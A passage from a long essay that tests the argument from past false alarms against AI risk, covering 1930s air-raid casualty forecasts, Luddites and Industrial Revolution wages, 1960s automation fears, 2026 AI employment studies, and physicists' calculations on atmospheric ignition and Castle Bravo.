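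They reached 644 by estimating that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. They assumed that a third of these would attack France, then lowered the figure to account for British defences, bad weather and forced landings. Yet they warned that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours, more than they thought the whole bomber force could carry in a day. Titmuss attributes the higher figure to an allowance for the Germans' supposed love of the colossal.

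The Air Staff based its estimate of casualties per ton of bombs on the raids of 1917 and 1918. Across Britain, German bombs had caused about 16 casualties per ton during the First World War. In London, the rate was 52 per ton for sixteen night raids and 121 for two daytime raids. In 1924 the Air Staff decided that 50 per ton was a fair figure for crowded areas, with a third of the casualties killed and the rest wounded.

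This figure of 50 casualties per ton rested on 270 deaths, 818 injuries and an estimated 21 tons of bombs. A footnote in Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, lists problems with the sample. Two raids accounted for over 40 percent of the casualties, and one bomb killed or injured 123 people when it hit a printing works in Long Acre where people were sheltering in the basement. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and another 28 people were killed or injured in a rush for a shelter. A later official history put the tonnage at about 24.5. Using that tonnage and excluding the casualties from the shells and the rush lowers the rate to 38 per ton.

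Nobody had much evidence for the third number, the length of the attack. When the Committee of Imperial Defence considered in 1937 how to compensate civilians for death and injury, it assumed a 60-day attack and estimated 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured. That is 30,000 casualties a day, or 600 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties per ton, which is close to the Air Staff's figure of 644 tons. A third of the casualties are deaths, the proportion the Air Staff had proposed in 1924.

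Reports reached London that 42 tons of bombs had killed 1,000 people and injured 2,000 in Barcelona in March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War. From late 1938 the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department used a higher multiplier of 72 casualties per ton, made up of 24 dead, 24 badly hurt and 24 slightly hurt, though the split between bad and slight injuries was arbitrary. About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, which showed an average of 17.2 casualties per ton from 730 tons of bombs. Titmuss could not establish from the files whether all the ministries concerned saw this number, or what they made of it if they did.

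In *The expected holocaust* (Airminded, 2008), Holman combines the most pessimistic official figures into one forecast. He assumes 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day afterwards, and 48 people killed or seriously hurt per ton. That gives 168,000 casualties on the first day and about 2.15 million in 60 days. He mistakenly calls the total "fatalities", but half of these people would have been wounded. The corrected forecast is about 1.1 million dead, nearly twice the committee's 1937 figure.

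### The forecast against the Blitz

Germany did not attack London in force until a year after the war began. The Blitz, its main bombing campaign against British cities, lasted from 7 September 1940 to 16 May 1941 and killed between 40,000 and 43,000 civilians. The 1937 estimate was 10,000 deaths a day, about sixty times the actual rate of about 170. The forecast total was only about 14 times too high, because the bombing lasted four times as long as the committee had assumed.

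| | 1937 estimate | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs a day | about 600 | about 225 |
| Deaths per ton | about 17 | about 0.75 |
| Days | 60 | 252 |
| Deaths | 600,000 | 40,000 to 43,000 |

The figures for the Blitz are rough because they include all 57,000 tons that fell on the United Kingdom up to the end of 1941, some of it outside the dates of the Blitz. The true daily tonnage was therefore lower and the true number of deaths per ton a little higher. Even so, the planners' larger error was clearly in deaths per ton, which they overestimated by a factor of more than twenty, compared with a little under three for tonnage.

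The error in deaths per ton has two parts. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter, Titmuss calculates that a ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen. The Air Staff's figure of about 17 dead was therefore roughly four times too high even for the crowded places it was meant to describe. The other part is a factor of about six, because much of the tonnage fell elsewhere, with only about a seventh of the 57,000 tons falling on London. The committee's total makes sense only if nearly every bomb Germany could carry to Britain landed on a district as crowded as London.

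This also explains a disagreement between historians. Corum (1998), in *Inflated by Air*, a US Air War College study of casualty formulas, concludes that the pre-war formulas were wrong by a factor of twenty. He divides all the British dead by all the tons dropped on Britain and gets just under one death per ton. That is a fair test of the total, but it makes the multiplier look worse than it was, because the Air Staff had proposed it only for densely populated areas. Corum is also inconsistent about the source of the figure of 17 deaths per ton, which he credits first to the Royal Air Force (RAF) and later to Douhet.

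Even his figures for Germany are well below the forecasts. The British raid on Hamburg in July 1943 killed about 7.5 people per ton of bombs, and the raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed between 7 and 10. These raids were among the deadliest in Europe and used far larger bomber fleets than Germany ever sent to London, yet their death rate per ton was about half what British planners had expected on an ordinary night.

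Holman sums up the forecast attack as 100 times as intense as the Blitz and 10 times as devastating as all the bombing of the war. He took those ratios from graphs and rounded them to powers of ten. Calculated from his numbers, the ratio is about 67 for the worst month, September 1940, when just over 16,000 people were killed or seriously hurt. It is about 15 for the whole war, when 146,000 people were killed or seriously hurt.

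During the war, bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain. Corum gives between 422,000 and 500,000 for Germany. (His combined total of 990,000 for Britain, Germany and Japan is about 100,000 more than the sum of his separate figures.) The European toll, including the dead of France, Italy, Poland, the Soviet Union and other countries, was somewhere above 600,000. Almost six years of bombing across the continent therefore killed about as many people as the committee had expected to die in Britain in two months.

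People correctly expected bombers to attack cities and kill civilians by the tens of thousands, but they were badly wrong about how many would die and whether society would hold together. Because serious harm followed, the warning was not a false alarm in the strict sense, unlike the warning about bicycle face.

### The panic that officials expected

The forecasts of public behaviour were not based on a formula. A government committee reported in 1924 that bombing would affect morale out of all proportion to the physical damage, and that the most likely cause of chaos was the collapse of the people who ran vital public services. In 1931 another committee suggested a police cordon around London to stop people fleeing in panic. By 1938 the police wanted 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables to control the crowds leaving the city. Eighteen psychiatrists and other experts suggested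 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which Titmuss calculates would mean 3 to 4 million cases in six months.

Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found almost no sign that this fear rested on anything but instinct. The main evidence was that as many as 300,000 people had sheltered in London's underground stations on a single night in February 1918. Officials took this as a sign of weak nerves, though going deep underground during an air raid is sensible. Contrary evidence was available. Jones quotes a west London woman who wrote in October 1917 that she had got past the stage of being nervous. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that severe anxiety had been very rare there and the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness.

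In the autumn of 1940 German aircraft bombed London on 56 of 57 consecutive days and nights. People were frightened and exhausted, but there was no mass flight or breakdown, and no popular movement to surrender. British war production kept rising.

The government had prepared for mass death and panic but had thought little about people who would survive and lose their homes. According to Titmuss, a ton of high explosive on a large city made 80 people temporarily homeless and another 35 permanently homeless. By June 1941, bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, which surprised the authorities. They had also overlooked the accidents caused by blackouts, improvised beds and emergency water tanks. Titmuss counted 6,497 more accidental deaths among children and old people than peacetime rates would have produced, more than a tenth of the number the bombs killed directly.

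### Two defences of the forecasters

In the forecasters' defence, their warnings may have prevented some of the deaths they predicted. The government responded by evacuating children, handing out shelters and building a system of fighter defence. The casualty rate in London's outermost boroughs was only about a third of the rate in the centre, which shows how much it helped to move people even a few miles. Fear of the bomber also drove the search for a defence. Before radar, British fighters had perhaps ten minutes to react once bombers crossed the coast. Radar gave them 30 to 40 minutes, and their success by day pushed the Germans into bombing at night, when each ton of bombs caused fewer casualties.

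But shelters and evacuation would have had to prevent about two-thirds of all casualties to bring the rate down from 50 per ton to the 15 to 20 that British cities suffered. Titmuss thinks they explain part of the gap, but he also blames uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research into the effects of high explosive, and an exaggerated view of German strength. Barcelona's rate, 17.2 per ton, was within the range that British cities later suffered. Barcelona had shelters too, so we can't infer from these figures what would happen to an unprotected city, but a planner in the summer of 1939 could have used them to make a good forecast for a protected one.

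The planners' largest error about Germany was to assume that its air force had been built for a knock-out blow. *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939* (Overy, 1992) shows that it had not. The air force's manual forbade attacks on cities to spread terror, its main task was to support the army, and its own studies in 1939 found it incapable of a serious strategic campaign against Britain. The blow that London expected in September 1939 would not have come even if Britain had taken no precautions.

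The other defence is that the forecasters were early. In August 1945 one atomic bomb killed about 70,000 people in Hiroshima by the American estimate and 140,000 by the Japanese one, so even on the lower figure a single aircraft killed more people in a day than the Blitz had in eight months. Overy says that the theory of air power had been ahead of the technology and that the two matched again after 1945. This defence doesn't work for the Air Staff, who were estimating what particular German aircraft could do in 1939. It is much stronger for the Foreign Secretary who asked the Cabinet in 1932 what aviation would be able to do in fifty years, given what it had achieved in fifteen. Anyone who concluded from the Blitz that air attack could never destroy a city would have been wrong within five years.

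### Empty beds and the Munich settlement

The forecast affected both hospital planning and patient care. The Ministry of Health used the Air Staff's tonnages to estimate that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The government eventually planned for 750,000, and Corum reports that air-raid casualties never needed more than 6,000. According to The Spectator's (1950) review of Titmuss's book, hospitals emptied their beds when war broke out and sent patients home untreated to make room for casualties who did not arrive.

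The Home Office also calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials in lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. The Cabinet had decided in April 1937 that it could not insure property against bombing. A new committee then used the Air Staff's figures to estimate damage of £550 million in the first three weeks. It concluded that owners could expect no more than partial compensation after the war, and the Cabinet accepted this in October 1938.

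The forecast also influenced how Britain rearmed. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, rewrote a plan to strengthen all three armed services. He cut the army's share by half and the navy's by 60 percent, and nearly doubled the money for the RAF. Alexander credits the steady development of air defence, which had begun well before Chamberlain, with victory in the Battle of Britain. He adds that the neglect of the army contributed to the fall of France, without which Britain would not have had to fight that battle.

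Historians disagree most about Munich, where in September 1938 Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. People certainly feared bombing at the time. Shortly before the settlement, the British general Edmund Ironside wrote in his diary that exposing the country to German air attack would be suicide, and about a third of the population of Paris left the city during the crisis. One historian quoted by Alexander considers belief in German air power probably the most important cause of appeasement in the 1930s. Others think that Chamberlain, by then prime minister, had a realistic view of Britain's economic and military weakness, and point out that most of the public supported him. He might well have made the same agreement with a better casualty estimate. But ministers who mistakenly expected hundreds of thousands of deaths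 within weeks had a powerful reason to avoid war.

### The trouble with multiplying guesses

The forecast daily death toll was sixty times too high because the forecasters made three errors that multiplied together, none of which looks absurd by itself. They overestimated the tonnage dropped each day by a factor of a little under three, and the deaths caused by each ton dropped on a city by a factor of about four. They also assumed that all the bombs would fall on crowded places, which inflated the forecast by another factor of about six.

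Caution made this worse. Officials had a duty to consider the worst case, and each did so for his own part of the calculation. If three numbers each have an independent one in ten chance of being as bad as the planner assumes, the chance that all three are that bad is one in a thousand. A planner can reasonably want to know about such a case, as long as everyone who uses the result knows how unlikely it is.

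Titmuss found that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the multiplier of 50 had come from, but they still applied it to each new tonnage figure. The Ministry of Health could not challenge the Air Staff on bombing. As the multiplier passed from one department to the next, officials came to treat a rough guess from sixteen raids as an established fact, and an expert who relied on it could sincerely say that other experts agreed.

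Forecasts about AI that multiply several guesses, such as the chances of each step toward a catastrophe, have the same weakness. They can just as easily come out too low, because three guesses that are each somewhat too low give a product that is far too low. The air-raid planners made low guesses too, underestimating how many homes a ton of bombs would damage.

A forecast can even be right because its errors cancel. In June 1940 two British scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, predicted what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. After the Germans raided the city that November, surveys found almost exactly the damage and casualties they had predicted. This success encouraged belief in a scientific bombing campaign against Germany, and a government book later celebrated it. Titmuss found that the Germans had sent 330 bombers and dropped half as many bombs as the two scientists had assumed,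 so each bomb had done about twice the harm they expected.

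## Machines and work: fears that partly came true

The machines of the Industrial Revolution ruined the trade of several hundred thousand skilled workers and, decades later, helped to make most people in Britain better off. People who argue from past false alarms often say that a feared technology transformed society instead of ruining it, which is misleading in this case because the machines did some of both. Historians can trace both changes in figures for pay and output, although they still dispute some of the figures.

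### What the Luddites and Ricardo feared

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. People now use their name for anyone who hates technology, but the Luddites wanted different things in different places. According to Mokyr and colleagues, those in Nottingham, where the riots started, cared more about low wages and working practices than about machinery. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. The clearest attempt to slow mechanisation came from Yorkshire's well-organised croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears.

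Historians disagree about what motivated the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832. Mokyr and colleagues think the rioters objected to cheap Irish migrant labour as much as to the machines. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) relies on newer research that ties the riots to the spread of threshing machines, which wiped out many labourers' winter earnings. If that is right, the rioters were right about what was making them poorer.

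Speaking in the House of Commons in 1819, David Ricardo denied that machines reduced employers' need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying that he had changed his mind and that replacing human labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to the labouring class.

He gave the example of a manufacturer who has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000 to live on. One year he sets half of them to build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of the usual goods. After he takes his £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to pay workers. He is as rich as before, because he now owns the machine, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

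Ricardo thought this was a rather special case. He expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually to more demand for labour. Mokyr and colleagues report this, yet they call him "so terribly wrong". That verdict is a little harsh, because he didn't predict that machinery would permanently reduce employment.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024) attributes Ricardo's change of mind to events. He had already heard the case against machinery from the writer John Barton in 1817 and rejected it. He then entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee that dealt with poor relief. That August, troops in Manchester broke up a political reform demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay. The explanation is plausible, though nobody has found a letter or speech in which Ricardo gives this as his reason.

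### The handloom weavers

Machines had first made the weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still wove it on handlooms, mostly at home. The work was easy to learn and needed little money to start, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. Many of them were former spinners. Anyone watching this in the 1790s had good evidence that a machine that destroyed one job would soon create a better one.

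Then weavers' pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson give average weekly earnings of 240 old pence (£1) in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Prices did not fall as much, so weavers' pay, adjusted for the cost of living, had more than halved by 1820. In the good years a weaver could reportedly live well on four days' work a week, but by the 1830s many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. The weavers who described these conditions to Parliament were asking for help and may have exaggerated, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

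Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came too early for the power loom, the usual explanation, to be the only cause. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when factories employed some 11,000 weavers and 240,000 still worked by hand. By then, handloom weavers' pay had already dropped by more than half, probably in part because so many people had crowded into an easy trade. Like London's cowkeepers later, the weavers faced several pressures at once. The power loom mattered much more after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver, and Crafts reports that only 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850.

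Handloom weavers were slow to leave their trade, even though by 1820 the average factory worker in the cotton industry earned a quarter more than they did. The factories had too few jobs for them all, and employers preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline enough to accept lower pay.

### Output grew faster than wages

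The weavers' losses do not show how the working class as a whole fared. Friedrich Engels, who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, claimed in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the preceding decades, which Allen calls "Engels' pause". *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

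Allen explains the change with a model of saving and investment. New technology increased the demand for capital, which raised the return on it from about 10 percent a year in the late 18th century to over 20 percent by the middle of the 19th. Capital owners saved part of these profits and invested them in more capital. By Allen's estimate, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to around half before investment caught up with what the technology required. After that, wages grew in line with output.

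Crafts rechecked the arithmetic and found a smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages. Allen's method should have given 39 percent growth in output per worker, and newer estimates of national output give 38 percent. The 12 percent rise in real wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, and it becomes 18 percent with Allen's preferred measure of prices.

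Other historians think wages rose much faster than that. Most wage series use the pay of workers hired by the day. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead collected the pay of workers hired by the year, and in *Unreal wages* (2018) they argue that day wages understate what workers earned during the Industrial Revolution. Gregory Clark's series rises even faster than theirs.

| Measure | Growth, 1780 to 1840 |
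|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer estimates used by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's wage series shows no pause, and Humphries and Weisdorf's shows hardly any. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these more optimistic series, so he kept the more pessimistic one and tested whether Allen's conclusion held with better output data.

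Crafts concluded that Allen was wrong about labour's share of national income. Historians judge how well workers lived by comparing their pay with the prices of what they bought, which was largely food. Calculating labour's share of national income requires comparing pay with the prices of everything the country produced. The two sets of prices diverged because British factories were exporting cotton goods that kept getting cheaper, which did little for a family buying bread. Allen lacked good figures for the second set and had to use the first. With the right prices, Crafts found that labour received about 56 percent of national income in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had estimated that its share fell to 44 percent. Profits did grow as a share of income, but the gain came out of landowners' rents.

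Crafts attributes the slow rise in wages mainly to slow productivity growth. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. The population was also growing more than twice as fast as the old economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts estimates that without industrial growth, this increase in population would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Flat wages may therefore have been a good result by comparison.

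The weavers still suffered losses that Crafts calls devastating. Even Clark's series shows little rise in average real wages until well into the 1810s. Mokyr and colleagues point out that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity, so a man who started work in 1780 could have died before machinery made him any richer.

### Why workers gained in the end

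Mokyr and colleagues studied three anxieties about technology and argue that one of them, the fear of mass unemployment, turned out to be largely wrong because the machines of the time could do only a few of the things people do. People still had to repair the machines, supervise the factories and keep the accounts. New products also created whole industries that economists of the time essentially failed to foresee, and a weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator.

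The historians are more sympathetic to the second anxiety, that machines would make work less human. Workers complained about long hours, fines and locked gates, and accidents in the mills were gruesome. But the historians warn against idealising earlier work. People may have worked short weeks before the Industrial Revolution because they were often ill or hungry and needed to recover. In their summary for LSE, they add that people now worry about irregular gig work, roughly the reverse of the old complaint about factory hours. They think workers can probably adjust to it, and they may well be right, but people can also adjust to work that is bad for them.

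The third anxiety was that progress would run out. In 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the important fundamental laws of physical science had all been discovered. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen feared that innovation was exhausted and growth was over. Mokyr and colleagues think such fears were mistaken and still are. A list of failed predictions about technology should include these, because they underestimated it.

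Acemoglu and Johnson agree that workers eventually gained but deny that the gains were automatic. Employers hire according to what one more worker would add, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. Suppose a factory replaces ten weavers with a machine and one person to mind it. Output per worker rises greatly, but the owner may have no use for another weaver at a decent wage. Workers as a group gain if other trades expand enough to hire those displaced, as weaving did when yarn became cheap, or if technology creates new tasks, as the railways did from the 1830s.

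Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and for much of the early Industrial Revolution workers had no legal right to bargain together. Factory owners informally agreed not to hire anyone who had quit another local employer. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the wider prosperity after about 1850 to new kinds of work and the spread of voting rights and trade unions. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey likewise treats the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI. He relies on Allen's figures of 46 and 12 percent, so Crafts's corrections weaken his numbers, but they don't affect the account of the weavers.

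Historians broadly agree that real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884, so their votes can't have started the rise. Votes and unions may have helped to sustain it, since wages grew somewhat faster than output per worker between 1860 and 1900.

### The Triple Revolution and other forecasts of mass unemployment

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. Two of the revolutions were in weapons and civil rights. The third was "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery, which they thought would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They argued that jobs could then no longer be the main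 way of distributing income, so they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

"The Triple Revolution" said in 1964 that a new era was already beginning, so it is fair to judge its forecast by the years that followed. American unemployment fell from an average of 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent by 1969, while the number of people employed rose by more than 8 million.

Forecasters had blamed computers for unemployment that came from a shortage of spending. A national commission on automation concluded in 1966 that unemployment had stayed high because demand had not kept up with rising productivity and a growing labour force. A large tax cut and then the Vietnam War increased spending, and employers hired more people. Computers of the 1960s could also do only a narrow range of tasks, so plenty of work remained for people in schools, hospitals, shops and offices.

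The memorandum was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the harm it predicted never came and the warning was not what prevented it. The federal government never adopted the guaranteed income, and Johnson had signed the tax cut the month before the memorandum arrived. Without the tax cut, unemployment might have stayed above 5 percent, but that is far from the end of work.

Other forecasters made the same mistake in earlier slumps. In 1935, during the Great Depression, the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worries about technology have often appeared when growth was weak. But they can also appear when the economy is strong. In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader who predicted that within thirty years the world might need as little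 as 2 percent of its labour force to produce everything people wanted. When the thirty years ended in 2025, most of the world's labour force still had jobs.

Studies of AI's effects on jobs in 2026 have mixed findings and mostly concern young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of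 the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) also reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but adds that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

Canadian figures suggest otherwise. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada compared the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI might more easily replace people. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggled to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. An observer in 1815 would have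 had similar trouble separating the effects of the power loom from those of the end of a long war and a crowded trade.

### Losses that later generations stopped counting

The weavers also lost things that wages don't measure. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, described families who wove together at home, where "work did not prevent conversation or singing". They were often poor, but they ate when they chose and had no factory bell. Their reluctance to enter the mills suggests that they valued this way of working, although the shortage of other jobs makes it impossible to say how much. Their great-grandchildren, who grew up expecting to leave home for work at a fixed hour, would hardly have seen its disappearance as a loss.

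In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 makes this point about technology in general. People warned that books would weaken memory, that machines would take textile workers' jobs and that coffee shops would upset the social order. According to the essay, all of this happened. Few people now recite long poems from memory, and revolutionaries did meet in coffee shops. People in the past would probably think modern life poorer because it lacks recitation and communal singing, and because children no longer roam on their own.

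The essay says that most of the inventions were worth having, and admits that the prophets got many details wrong and often exaggerated. But it argues that modern readers call the old warnings false partly because they no longer care about what the prophets wanted to protect. Socrates would have considered the decline of memorisation a serious harm, while a modern reader who can look everything up sees no harm in it. So the second premise of the argument from past false alarms, that the disasters did not happen, depends on whose values define a disaster.

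This is a good reason to be careful with cases such as writing and the factory. It matters much less for fears of unemployment, famine or death, which people in 1800 and people today would judge in much the same way. Human extinction would leave no later generations whose changed values could make it acceptable.

The essay's author may also have chosen examples that fit the argument. Anyone can find warnings that came true, just as Dossier could find nine that did not. The essay is also too quick to count some warnings as having come true. It includes the panic over the game *Dungeons & Dragons* because players now happily accept a devil or an orc as a hero, but parents in the 1980s feared that their children would start worshipping the devil, and very few did. It gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. To find out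 how often such warnings come true, someone would have to collect them without knowing how they turned out, and decide in advance what would count as coming true.

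## Dangers judged by calculation: bombs, particle colliders and nanomachines

Railways and power looms threatened trades and ways of life, and people expected even bombers to leave survivors, but a few later fears concerned the end of the world. Physicists examined some of these by calculation before anyone ran the experiment, because a mistake might kill everyone who could correct it.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

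In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller pointed out that the heat might also start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if the bomb made some nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released made their neighbours fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Chicago to discuss this possibility with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory there.

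Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). According to a popular story, he would let the work go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper on supervising AI, Engels, Baek and colleagues give the number as three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal.

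Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, soon decided that ignition was incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in a 1991 interview that forms the core of Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the case for safety rested on theory when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945.

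Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument a year later in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates.

The energy gain came from fusion. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide and rearrange themselves can release up to 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, the usual unit of energy in nuclear physics). The three men did not know how often colliding nuclei would react, so they assumed that any two that touched would react and release the full amount. The energy loss came from radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them.

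They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". A reaction could sustain itself only if the factor fell below 1, and they found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air around a real explosion reaches a few million degrees. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then the three men expected a further loss of energy from the electrons to stop the reaction.

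A margin of 1.6 would be thin for a bridge, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately exaggerated the danger. The air-raid planners of the 1930s also combined worst-case assumptions, which made their forecast misleading because ministers took it as a guide to what would probably happen. Konopinski and his colleagues only wanted to know whether a catastrophe was possible. Pessimistic assumptions help answer that question, because if the fire dies out even on the worst assumptions, it will die out on realistic ones.

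LA-602 ends with the caveats that the air might burn in some less simple way and that its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to provide that support, and its measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the young experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

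Bethe also made an argument that needed far less arithmetic. In an article first printed in 1946 and posted online in 2020, he pointed out that the centres of ordinary stars, at about 20 million degrees, are much hotter than the material surrounding a bomb, so nuclear reactions there must be more frequent. Yet stars burn for billions of years. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

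The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the air would not have burned whether or not anyone had checked. But the people who raised it were building the bomb, and they settled the question by studying nitrogen. They could also have reached the right answer by noting that earlier scares had proved false, but they would have learned nothing about nitrogen that way.

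### The bomb that was more than twice as big as expected

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a later test in the same series, Castle Romeo, produced 11 megatons, about three times its predicted yield.

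The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium. Natural lithium has two forms, and the designers wanted lithium-6, because neutrons turn it into tritium, a fusion fuel. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they supposedly treated as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and made extra tritium. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use Bravo as their main example of experts who had the right theory but left something out of their model.

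This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they both work, show lithium-7 played only a minor part in Bravo's yield. They asked the rival laboratory at Livermore to check, and its codes gave similar results. The old explanation was plausible because Los Alamos's estimate of how readily lithium-7 makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they modelled materials under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be known. Their paper only summarises the new calculations, so outsiders can't check the details.

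Bravo is still a good example of a failed calculation, perhaps a better one than before. Some of the world's best physicists were wrong by a factor of more than two about the yield of a device they had designed, and their successors repeated a mistaken explanation for decades. An error of that size in LA-602 would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but it would have made no difference at the temperatures that bombs actually produce in air, where the margin was enormous.

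### Strangelets, black holes and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek called one such disaster "not plausible", which prompted a surge of questions from the media, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Wilczek then joined three colleagues in a formal safety review.

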